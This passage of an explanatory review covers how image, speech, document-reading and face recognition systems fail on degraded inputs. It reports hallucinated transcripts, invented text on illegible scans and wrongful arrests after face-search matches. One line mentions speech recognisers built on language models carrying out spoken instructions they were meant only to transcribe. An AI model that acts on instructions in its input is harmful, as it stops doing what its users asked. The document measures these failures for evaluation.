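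As the photographs got worse, people's answers stayed roughly evenly spread across the categories, while the networks' answers became concentrated in fewer of them. With strong noise, the network ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost everything. With phase noise, which shifts the wave patterns that make up a picture, it favoured "dog" and "bird". The frequency of each category in the training data did not fully explain these preferences.

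On a test with 16 equally common categories, a network that always answers "bottle" scores 6.25%, the same as guessing, but it gets every bottle right. Someone who tested it only on bottles would conclude that noise doesn't reduce its accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues found that training a network on one kind of image distortion helped only with that kind. The networks beat people on the distortion they were trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people.

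All these networks are old. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) reanalysed the 2018 data and added 15 newer systems to see whether they behave differently. It measured lopsided confusion, such as mistaking bears for dogs more often than dogs for bears. In the 2018 data, people showed some lopsidedness in 71% of category pairs, averaging 4 percentage points, while the networks showed it in 54% of pairs, averaging 14 points. The newer systems also had fewer but stronger lopsided confusions than people. The networks' most common wrong answer changed more from one distortion to another than people's did.

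Caglar and colleagues also tested three networks on ImageNet-C, a set of damaged photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks' errors were spread over the equivalent of about 4 to 24 categories, compared with about 46 for simulated errors that were more evenly spread. Some concentration is expected, since ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds and networks often mistake one terrier for another even in clean pictures. The study mainly compares networks with people rather than one damage level with the next. It shows that newer networks still make concentrated errors, but the evidence that concentration grows with damage is mostly from 2018.

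The change in accuracy understates how much a model's answers change. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that heavier damage weakened correct answers and moved some wrong ones towards being correct. In the test by Saxena and colleagues, about 8% of answers switched between right and wrong at the severe level, but accuracy fell by only 4.5 points.

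### Small objects disappear from street scenes

A model can label most of a street scene correctly and still miss the only pedestrian. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, tested this on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with a human label for every pixel. They darkened the photographs, added motion blur or covered part of each with a rectangle, each at three levels of severity.

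Part of the study concerns segmentation models, which assign every pixel to one of 19 classes. The usual score for a class is intersection over union:

IoU = pixels that both the model and the human label assign to the class ÷ pixels that either assigns to it

The table gives the scores of one such model, DeepLabV3+, in per cent. Cheng and Li number the classes without naming them, so the names here are correct only if their numbering follows the dataset's standard order.

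| | Clean | Severe low light | Severe motion blur | Severe occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 classes | 77 | 26 | 43 | 41 |
| Road | 98 | 82 | 84 | 76 |
| Car | 93 | 41 | 76 | 56 |
| Truck | 79 | 3 | 57 | 8 |
| Person | 78 | 38 | 46 | 50 |
| Traffic sign | 74 | 14 | 33 | 53 |
| Traffic light | 69 | 26 | 15 | 50 |

Average scores are nearly the same under severe blur and severe occlusion. But traffic lights score 15 under blur and 50 under occlusion, while trucks score 57 under blur and 8 under occlusion. Someone who saw only the averages would think blur and occlusion were about equally dangerous at a junction.

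Cheng and Li describe the overall decline as moderate, which is true only at mild levels of degradation. In mild low light, the average score fell from 77 to 73, while the score for traffic lights fell from 69 to 58. In severe low light, the average fell by two thirds, so it hardly hid the problem. The share of correctly labelled pixels would hide more, because roads and buildings fill most of a street photograph.

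IoU also combines misses and false positives into one score, although a car that fails to see a real truck has a different problem from one that brakes for an imaginary truck. The score for trucks fell from 79 to 17 when the rectangle covered only 8% of the picture. A rectangle that small can't have hidden most of the trucks, so the model probably labelled many of the rectangles as trucks.

The study's title and abstract are about vision-language models, but its evidence on them is much weaker. Cheng and Li counted the pictures in which a model failed to mention at least one kind of safety-critical object present. On clean pictures, this omission rate was already 94% for CLIP, 92% for SigLIP and 72% for Qwen2-VL, the three models they tested. In severe low light, the rates were 94%, 86% and 70%. The largest rises were Qwen2-VL's, to 86% in severe motion blur and 84% in moderate occlusion.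 The measure is very strict, since leaving out one kind of object counts as much as leaving out all of them, so the rate had little room to rise.

Cheng and Li also asked the models whether it was safe to drive on. Qwen2-VL gave a usable yes or no for only 4% of the clean pictures, and Cheng and Li counted unclear answers as wrong, so its error rate started at 100%. The study is fair evidence that a segmentation model misses signs and traffic lights in bad conditions, but it doesn't establish that vision-language models do. A better test would count misses and false reports for each kind of object.

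### Wrong, missing and extra words in speech

The standard score for speech recognition already distinguishes three kinds of error. Software lines up the transcript with a correct reference text, using as few edits as possible, and counts the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

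Suppose a nurse says "do not take the white tablets before your evening meal" and the transcript reads "do take the white tablets after your evening meal okay". The transcript has one deletion ("not"), one substitution ("after" for "before") and one insertion ("okay"). The nurse said ten words, so the word error rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. Each error adds 10 percentage points, although the missing "not" reverses the instruction and the extra "okay" is harmless. For the body-camera audio in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions in 484 words give a rate of 32.4%.

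In moderate noise, most speech recognition errors may be wrong words rather than missing or extra ones. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-controlled memory assistant, reports word error rates of 7.24%, 9.29% and 10.58% at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 10 and 5 dB. Wrong words account for 6.77, 8.67 and 9.85 points of those rates, and missing and extra words together for at most 0.75 points. The mix of errors is nearly the same at all three levels, though the 5 dB result is based on about half as many clips as the others.

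Other kinds of noise produce a different mix of mistakes. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 272 simulated doctor-patient consultations and added either steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic or the speech of other people. They then transcribed the recordings with Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's open speech recogniser.

| | Clean | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
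| Word error rate, steady noise | 16.5% | 17.3% | 18.0% | 20.6% |
| Extra words, steady noise | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Extra words, background speech | 3.0% | 4.7% | 8.3% | 14.6% |

Background speech increased the number of extra words in the transcripts nearly fivefold, while steady noise slightly reduced it. Some of the extra words may be accurate transcriptions of the wrong person. In one of the study's examples, a patient with a sore ankle appears to say that they take metformin, a diabetes drug.

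Steady noise hardly changed the word error rate, but it did more harm to the meaning. Jiang and colleagues checked whether each transcript reversed any medical statement, such as turning "no fever" into "fever". The share of consultations with at least one such error rose from 19.1% with clean audio to 39.7% with steady noise at 5 dB. Consultations last over ten minutes on average, and one error anywhere in a consultation is enough for it to count.

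In heavy noise, dictation systems can leave out whole stretches of speech. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) compared 11 dictation systems in October and early November 2026. They work for a company that makes dictation software, but they have published their code and most of their data. One test used 100 sentences that a distant microphone had recorded while several people talked in the background. Error rates rose from 2–5% on the clean originals to 39–95% on these recordings, mostly because the systems left out words.

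Systems with similar error rates made different kinds of mistakes. Whisper had an error rate of 62.5%, with 17.7 points from wrong words and 41.6 from missing ones. ElevenLabs' system had an error rate of 66.6%, with 33.9 points from wrong words and 25.7 from missing ones. Google's Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 recordings, and Mansoor and colleagues counted these empty outputs as missing words. A user would probably notice an empty message and try again, but might not notice a missing clause.

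Extra words stayed below 7.5% for every system, so the systems did not write down the background talk. Jiang and colleagues found otherwise, perhaps because one clear voice in the background is easier to transcribe than a crowd.

Whispered speech shows the same difference. In a quiet room, Zoom's system and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered messages, Zoom's rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's to only 8.8%, and missing words accounted for nearly all of the gap. There were only 16 whispered messages, all from one person, but a test with 107 speakers gave a similar result, 25.0% for Zoom and 2.1% for OpenAI. In four of the 16 messages, one of AssemblyAI's systems dropped at least the last three words, and a reader can easily mistake the cutoff for the end of the message.

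### Transcripts of things nobody said

Recognisers can also write whole sentences that nobody spoke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Koenecke and colleagues documented this in *Careless Whisper* (2024) by running Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on language disorders. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses.

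Later studies have often used audio without speech, because any text the system produces must then be invented. Word error rate can't be calculated for this audio because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. The simple alternative is the share of clips for which the system produces any text.

The share of clips for which Whisper writes text depends heavily on the test. *Hallucination Space Projection* reports that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of the clips in a test by Barański and colleagues (2025). The same model wrote text for 86.9% of the clips that Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. The difference must come from the clips, the settings or the scoring, so neither figure is a general rate for Whisper.

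*The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why Whisper sometimes writes words for silent clips. Whisper builds a transcript one piece of text at a time. At each step it scores every possible piece and a marker that ends the transcript, then picks the option with the highest score. On a silent clip, the end marker should score highest at the first step. Borodin and colleagues found that the marker's score does distinguish silence from speech, but often remains below the score of some word. Whisper then writes that word and tends to continue.

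An obvious remedy is to add a constant to the end marker's score. In a small version of Whisper, this cut the share of speechless clips that were transcribed as text from 96.2% to 24.3%, but it also erased the transcripts of 7.4% of clips with speech. A stronger change to the model cut the share to 0.2% but erased 67.7% of the speech. Placing a separate speech detector in front of the model worked better, cutting the share to 1.3% while losing at most 10% of the clips with speech.

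Speech detectors can mistake quiet speech for silence. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, self-hosted Whisper produced text for six of ten clips without speech, usually a stray full stop or "so". Using a detector called Silero to remove apparent silence first eliminated the invented text, but raised the error rate on whispered speech from 10.1% to 51.4%. With another detector, TEN, the error rate on whispered speech was 10.7%, and two of the ten clips still produced text. A developer who reported only the drop in invented text would leave out Silero's main drawback, the extra errors on whispered speech.

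*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that several newer recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR, still wrote text for 25% to 36% of recordings that should have produced none. OpenAI's current streaming version of Whisper wrote nothing for Mansoor and colleagues' ten clips without speech, though that is a small sample.

Models often invent the same few phrases. *HALAS* (2026), a dataset in which people marked the invented text, lists "okay" and "thank you" among 13 phrases common to every model tested. A filter could remove these phrases, but it would also remove a real "thank you".

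Recognisers built on language models can also translate speech when they should transcribe it, or carry out a spoken instruction when they should write it down, as *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes. The categories of substitution, deletion and insertion describe these failures poorly.

When a recording contains real speech, it is hard to prove that noise makes models invent more, though this seems plausible. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports invention rates of up to 20% on CallHome, a noisy collection, and consistently low rates on VoxPopuli, a cleaner one. However, its automatic labels depend partly on word error rate, which noise raises anyway, so some of the apparent inventions may be ordinary mishearing.

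### Plausible text where a document is illegible

When part of a page is illegible, a model reading it can leave a gap, mark the text as unreadable, produce obvious nonsense or supply plausible wrong words. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) studies this by comparing vision-language models with traditional text-reading software on 175 scans from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship, mostly typewritten pages with heavy noise from microfilm.

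The vision-language models usually had a lower character error rate, which works like word error rate but counts characters. The best model, Qwen 3.6, had a median of 1.7% per page, compared with 11.9% for Tesseract, a widely used traditional program. But Qwen's mean was 11.2%, which implies that it failed badly on a minority of pages.

Most of the vision-language models wrote plausible words for a region with no readable text, even though Gardella and colleagues had told them, where the prompt allowed it, not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages. Different models wrote different words for the same region, which suggests that the words came from language patterns the models had learned and not from the page.

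Not every invention comes from damage. Some models replaced names of people and countries with others, usually where the original was clearly legible, or added names to lists. Gardella and colleagues also did not sort the scans by level of degradation, so their examples show that illegible text can trigger invention, but not how quickly invention increases as a page gets worse.

Plausible errors are harder to catch than garbled ones. If "Pérez" becomes "P3r?z", a reader notices and a spelling checker flags it. If it becomes "López", the page still looks correct but the record names the wrong person. The three changed characters raise the error rate of a 2,000-character page by only 0.15 percentage points. Someone has to compare the name with the scan to find the error. A quicker first check is to run two different models and inspect the passages where they disagree, though this misses any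 error that both models make.

A better test would record which characters are still legible. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) does this for artificially damaged identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, and tests whether models answer only from what they can read. A small model trained to do so scored about 28 points higher than GPT-4o on giving answers without invented content. GPT-4o is now old, but the gain suggests that training can make a model leave gaps where it cannot read the text.

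### Medical advice from imperfect text

Errors in a text matter more when another model acts on it. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) notes that language models handle slang and typing errors better than earlier software did. But a model can understand a message and still change its advice because of the wording.

In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), models and clinicians read descriptions of patients and judged whether each patient could manage at home, should come in for a visit or needed further resources. When the patient's gender or the style of language changed but the medical content stayed the same, the models changed their recommendations more than the clinicians did. This is only indirect evidence about degraded text, because a change of style need not remove any information. It does show why a test needs to compare the advice for each patient before and after a change,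 because accuracy stays the same if some patients start wrongly getting advice to stay at home and equally many others stop getting it.

Jiang and colleagues tested text with real losses by giving the transcripts of their consultations to a language model, Qwen3-235B, which wrote a structured medical note and rated the urgency of each case on a three-point scale. Another model, GPT-5.2, compared the notes with a list of facts that doctors had checked. It rated 13.6% of the notes from clean audio as unsafe. With steady noise at 15 dB, the share rose to 27.2%, although the word error rate rose by only 0.7 points. The share was 25.7% at 10 dB and 40.4% at 5 dB.

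The urgency rating barely reflected this. Even at 5 dB, it matched the rating from clean audio in 91.5% of cases, so a hospital that checked only whether the ratings were stable would conclude that steady noise was mostly harmless.

With background speech, most of the errors that Jiang and colleagues measured were false positives. At 15 dB, 75.4% of the notes contained a new false warning about something safety-critical. The noise led the model to underrate the urgency in 2.2% of cases at 15 dB and 7.7% at 5 dB. The rates for the two kinds of error are not directly comparable, because a note has many chances to contain a false warning and only one urgency rating. But underrating the urgency may be more dangerous, since a patient with an urgent problem could wait too long.

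Jiang and colleagues also tried a safeguard that removed important claims unless the model could quote the transcript in support. At 5 dB with steady noise, this cut the share of unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5%. The safeguard can't correct a faulty transcript, so if the recogniser has dropped a "not", the model can still quote the transcript in support of the wrong claim.

### What an error table should separate

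An error table needs a row for clean inputs, because many of these errors also occur on them. The same items should appear at every degradation level, so that readers can see which answers changed. The errors to count depend on the task. Face search and the detection of AI-generated images, which later sections cover, need at least separate false positive and false negative rates.

| Task | What to count separately at each level |
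|---|---|
| Naming objects | Errors for each true category, and the share of all answers that go to each category |
| Describing scenes | Misses and false reports for each kind of object, with the number of such objects in the test |
| Transcribing speech | Wrong, missing and extra words; long gaps and cut-off endings; text written for clips without speech; changes to negations, numbers and names |
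| Reading documents | Gaps, passages marked unreadable, visible garbling and plausible wrong text, with separate counts for legible and illegible passages |
| Giving advice from text | Advice that is too cautious, advice that is not cautious enough, and changes from the advice given on the clean version |

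## What happens to false matches when a face search starts from a poor photograph?

A one-to-many face search compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe, with a gallery of photographs of known people. For example, the probe might be a still from a shop's security camera, and the gallery might be a police force's custody photographs. The search produces a false positive when it returns the wrong person as a possible match, and a false negative when it fails to return the right person even though they are in the gallery.

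One experiment found that a blurred probe photo produces more false positives, as one would expect, but another found the opposite. The disagreement comes mostly from the rule the software uses to choose which people to return as possible matches.

### Thresholds and ranked lists

The software converts each face into a list of numbers. ArcFace, an open-source system that several of the studies below use, produces 512 numbers per face. The closer a gallery photograph's numbers are to the probe's, the higher the similarity score the software gives it.

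If the search uses a fixed threshold, the software returns every photograph that scores above it, which could mean dozens of people or nobody. A ranked list always contains a set number of the highest-scoring photographs, however low their scores are.

Commercial software often combines a ranked list with a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Cognitec NPL Equitability Report* (2025), a British test of a system for police searches, describes one setting for the length of the list and another for the threshold. An operator who sets the threshold very low in effect gets a ranked list. The laboratory's *Idemia NPL Equitability Report* (2025) also covers searches in which an officer photographs someone with a mobile device. Unlike a detective working from old camera footage, that officer can take another picture if the first is poor.

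### Two studies with opposite results

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested the ArcFace matcher at a fixed threshold, which was the one the software's developers recommend. They generated 50,000 artificial faces, drew a gallery of 167 from them, and searched it with 167 probes, 83 of people in the gallery and 84 of people not in it. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution one at a time, and ran the experiment 256 times.

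False positives were most common when the probe was close to its original quality, and they became rarer as the damage increased. False negatives became more common, especially with blur and low resolution. Low contrast or excessive brightness could also produce many false positives, so the peak was not exactly at clean quality. Cuellar and colleagues write in their discussion section that both kinds of error increase with degradation, but their results show this only for false negatives.

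Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, examined only the top-ranked match in each search. They used MORPH, which contains 127,317 real photographs of 26,400 people, roughly equal in quality to identity-document photographs. They used each person's latest photograph as the probe and put the older ones in the gallery. They blurred the probes with a sigma of 1 to 5 pixels and, in a separate test, shrank them from 224 by 224 pixels to as little as 28 by 28. They counted a false identification whenever a wrong person scored higher than the right one.

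False identifications were rare with the original probes but rose sharply once blur or loss of resolution passed a certain point. With ArcFace, a wrong person came first for more than 1% of women's probes at the heaviest blur and for more than 10% at the lowest resolution. At 28 by 28 pixels, the eyes are only about 10 pixels apart. Two other matchers, AdaFace and MagFace, showed the same pattern, although their developers designed their training to account for image quality.

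### How both results can be true

Bhatta and colleagues also plotted the scores and found that as the probe photographs got worse, the right person's score fell a long way, while the highest score among the wrong people hardly changed. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that degradation lowers wrong people's scores too. The two accounts are compatible, because even a very small drop can push a wrong person's score below the threshold if it was only just above it.

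These made-up scores show what happens under each rule, with a threshold of 0.50.

| Probe | Right person's score | Best wrong person's score | Above the threshold | Top of the ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.52 | Both | Right person |
| Moderate | 0.55 | 0.48 | Right person only | Right person |
| Poor | 0.40 | 0.45 | Nobody | Wrong person |

With the threshold, the good probe produces the only false positive and the poor probe produces the only false negative, as Cuellar and colleagues found. With the ranked list, the poor probe produces the only false identification, as Bhatta and colleagues found. Both teams used versions of ArcFace, so the choice of matcher probably explains little of their disagreement.

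A fixed threshold therefore gives innocent people some protection against poor photographs, but only if the operator accepts an empty result. In the last row, lowering the threshold to 0.42 would return only the wrong person. An operator can also alter the probe until the search returns someone. Cuellar and colleagues describe a police officer who copied facial features from sharper pictures and pasted them onto a low-quality photograph of a suspect before searching.

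### When the right person is not in the gallery

If the gallery has no photograph of the right person, every candidate is a false positive. With the scores in the table, a search with the threshold would return the wrong person for the good probe and nobody for the other two. The ranked list would put the wrong person first for all three probes.

Bhatta and colleagues left this case out of their false identification rates, although they note that it is common in practice. It can matter more than the quality of the photograph. Let g be the share of searches in which the right person is in the gallery, and e the share of those searches that put a wrong person first:

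share of all searches with a wrong person first = g × e + (1 − g)

Suppose the right person is in the gallery in 60% of searches, and e is the share of those searches that rank someone else first. A wrong person then comes first in 40.6% of all searches if e is 1%, and in 46% if e is 10%. Most of these errors come from the other 40% of searches, where the right person is not in the gallery.

A detective usually doesn't know whether the right person is in the gallery, and a poor photograph makes it harder to tell. With a good photograph, the right person might score 0.80, well above a lookalike's 0.52. With a poor one, the right person might score 0.40 and the lookalike 0.45, so the top score can be low whether or not the right person is in the gallery.

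*Are you In or Out (of gallery)* (2025) proposes a way to tell whether the top candidate is the person in the probe or only a lookalike, when the gallery has several photographs of each person. If the candidate is the right person, their other photographs should also rank high. If the candidate is a lookalike, the other photographs are likely to rank lower. The study reports that the method remained very accurate with the better matchers, even for degraded probes. The method doesn't help when the gallery has only one photograph of the candidate.

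### Differences by sex and race

Bhatta and colleagues measured how far apart the scores of right and wrong people were for each group:

d′ = difference between the two average scores ÷ √(mean of the two variances)

A higher d′ means less overlap and therefore fewer confusions. With undamaged photographs and equal numbers of people and pictures in each group, ArcFace's d′ was 9.55 for Black men, 8.43 for white men, 6.84 for white women and 6.82 for Black women. Heavy blur and low resolution made the difference between the sexes matter much more. Both groups of women had the false identification rates of over 1% and over 10%, and the gap between women and men was much larger than that between Black and white people.

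Cuellar and colleagues found a different pattern with their fixed threshold. False positives were generally more common for Black people, especially Black women, and often least common for white men, but these gaps narrowed as the probe photos got worse. False negatives were more common for Asian and Black women, and those gaps widened.

The threshold can also explain why Black men were the easiest group to identify in one study while Black people had more false positives in the other. According to earlier research that Bhatta and colleagues summarise, Black men get higher scores than white men both when two photographs show the same man and when they show different men. This does little harm on a ranked list as long as the right man's score rises at least as much as the wrong man's. But when the same threshold applies to everyone, more false matches among Black men score above it.

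The size of such gaps also depends on the matcher. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (Norman, Agarwal and Farid, 2023) tested two matchers on undamaged synthetic faces. FaceNet, the older one, correctly identified 81.0% of white people and 76.0% of Black people, while ArcFace correctly identified 96.6% and 96.2%.

### Limits of the two experiments

Cuellar and colleagues used synthetic faces so they could rotate thousands of heads by a chosen angle, but matchers can perform differently on synthetic faces than on real ones. Norman and colleagues tested their matchers on picking the person in a probe image out of six similar faces. ArcFace was right 95.6% of the time with synthetic faces and 82.7% with real ones. Accuracy also fell at different rates for the two kinds of face as the researchers degraded the probe images. The two sets of results agreed only after the researchers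 adjusted the degradation settings for the synthetic faces.

The probes in the experiment by Cuellar and colleagues also appear to be edited copies of the gallery images. If so, an undamaged probe is identical to its match in the gallery, and the software should almost always find it. In a real search, the two photographs were taken on different days, often in different years. The photographs in MORPH vary in this way, which makes the study by Bhatta and colleagues more realistic in this respect.

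A gallery of 167 is tiny by police standards. A bigger gallery is likely to contain closer lookalikes, which make a large difference to accuracy. In the test by Norman and colleagues, FaceNet was right 75.5% of the time when the five wrong faces were the most similar ones available, and 94.9% when they were less similar.

Cuellar and colleagues note that their highest false positive rate was only a twentieth of their highest false negative rate. But they appear to count every comparison between two faces separately, so a search could return wrong people more often than that ratio suggests. A search for someone in a gallery of 167 compares their photograph with one right person and 166 wrong ones. At a false positive rate of 1% per comparison, it would return 1.7 wrong people on average.

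Both experiments also skipped a safeguard: software normally has to find a face in a picture before comparing it with others, and may reject the picture if it finds none. Cuellar and colleagues turned this check off, so the software scored even the worst images. Their lowest resolution reduced an image 1,024 pixels wide to a width of about 10 pixels. Bhatta and colleagues supplied faces that were already cropped and aligned. In practice, software would therefore reject some of the images that produced errors at the severe levels, unless an operator marked the face by hand.

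All the matchers were open-source, and those in the 2023 study are now old, so the direction of the results is probably more reliable than the percentages.

### Tests of commercial systems

The British test of Cognitec's commercial software gives some idea of how much the threshold matters. At a lower threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, about 25 times as high. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias.

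Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied for the less accurate setting after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The gallery held more than 19 million custody photographs. To a detective, a search that returns nobody looks like a failure, but it may be the correct result when the photograph is poor or the culprit has never been in custody.

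Live camera systems can produce very few false positives when the threshold is strict. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 with a threshold of 0.6, and that 2,067 of them were correct. These figures do not include wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, the error that should become more common in bad light.

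Neither set of figures separates good photographs from poor ones, so they can't show whether blur changes a commercial system's false positive rate as much as it does in the experiments with ArcFace.

### What police in Jacksonville did with the results

Many police agencies in Florida search a shared gallery through FACESNXT, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office maintains. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that the gallery holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving-licence photographs, and that 221 agencies have access. Under the system's terms of use, a result is only a lead for investigators and does not justify an arrest on its own.

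In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which presents one side's allegations in a lawsuit, says an officer then used a phone to photograph a computer screen showing the surveillance footage. It alleges that these phone pictures became the probe, so any glare and loss of detail from photographing the screen added to the poor quality of the footage. It also describes the face as low in resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

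A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and reported a "93% match" to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. According to the complaint, the sergeant did not mention how many other candidates the search had returned or warn that the picture was poor. The restaurant's manager, who had described the suspect as a regular customer, then picked Dillon out of six photographs. Licence-plate readers had no record of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date, but the detective left this out of his warrant application. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports that the sheriff's office declined to comment on the lawsuit.

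A 93% match is a similarity score and does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. For good photographs, Cuellar and colleagues cite a false positive rate of 0.0001%, or one in a million comparisons, so a search of 40 million photographs would return about 40 wrong ones. A low error rate for a single pair of pictures therefore doesn't mean that a match from a search of millions is reliable. They compare the 0.0001% with 0.1% for fingerprint examiners and conclude that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, which may be true for a single pair.

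An investigation by the same sheriff's office led to the arrest of Jalil Richardson over the sale of a stolen car. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that investigators ran a face search on surveillance footage from a car park and got an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. The sheriff's office replied that it was wrong to assume facial recognition had been the deciding factor.

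A clearer photograph would not have helped in a third Jacksonville case. The Florida Trib reports that someone took a man's pictures from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The search correctly identified the man, whom the Trib calls Nick, but officers wrongly assumed that he had also sent the pictures. The Trib found no sign that they had checked the account's records before they arrested him.

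### Wrongful arrests and photo lineups

In its June 2026 complaint, the ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face search results. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counted at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. These are minimum figures because some cases never become public. They can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many arrests nationwide have followed a face search. The Florida system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU.

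The evidence on image quality is also patchy. The ACLU describes the poor probe image in Dillon's case in detail. It also describes a 2015 case in which Jacksonville detectives searched with a poor photograph, and an analyst passed on Willie Allen Lynch's name despite a low confidence rating from the software. Lynch maintained that the match was false.

In other cases, there is no evidence that a poor image caused the false match. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota. According to her lawsuit, police in Fargo had searched with the photograph on a fake identity card, not with surveillance footage. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* adds her claims that no bank witness had identified her and no records placed her in the state. Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the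 same match but did not seek charges, because nothing else supported it.

In these cases, police failed to find independent evidence more often than they started from a bad photograph. They often sought confirmation, but they relied on a photo lineup for it. In more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup that included the software's candidate.

Such a lineup is a poor check on the search. The software has already picked a candidate from millions of people for looking like the culprit, and police then add photographs of people who look like the candidate. The candidate is therefore likely to resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the lineup does, and an honest witness with an imperfect memory will tend to choose that person.

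In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested witnesses with lineups in which the "suspect" was the top-ranked wrong match from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images. With larger galleries, witnesses were more likely to make a wrong identification and more confident in it. Florida's gallery is more than 1,600 times as large as the largest one tested, so the problem could be worse there.

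*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, concludes that how well reviewers catch false positives when they compare the candidate with the probe depends on the algorithm and its security setting. A poor probe presumably makes false positives harder to catch, because it may not show the scar or ear shape that would rule the candidate out.

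### Court rulings on arrests after a face search

In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue his lawsuit against a detective, Ryan Kilmer, over an arrest for cheque fraud that followed a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith as writing that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

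The photograph in this case seems to have been fairly good. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the bank's cameras had recorded the suspect's face unobstructed. The software linked a still from the footage to a mugshot of Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. According to the same account, Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair but had nothing else in common, differing in head shape, haircut, features and complexion. Kilmer wrote in the criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools". Osorio spent about two weeks in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska.

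The judge had to assume at this stage that Osorio's account was true, so the ruling is not a finding that Kilmer broke the law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

An earlier case in Detroit ended differently, possibly because of the lineup. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that a judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. A face search had led police to Woodruff, but the victim then picked her out of a lineup, so the officer had more evidence than the software's result. If the results of Argueta and colleagues hold outside the laboratory, that identification was much weaker evidence than it appeared to be. Detroit police have since changed their rules and no longer arrest people based on a face search alone or on a lineup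 that came from one.

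## Does a model's confidence fall when its accuracy does?

In most tests, confidence falls much less than accuracy. A single rule, such as checking by hand every answer with a confidence below 90%, therefore lets through many wrong answers on the worst inputs. If confidence fell in step with accuracy, such a rule might be enough, because more answers would fall below the threshold as inputs got worse, and nobody would need to know the level of degradation.

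There are two kinds of confidence. Internal confidence is a probability that software computes from the model's scores for the possible answers. Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when prompted for one, as in "Confidence: 85". Users of proprietary models often can't access the scores, so they have to rely on the stated number.

### Calibration error and ranking

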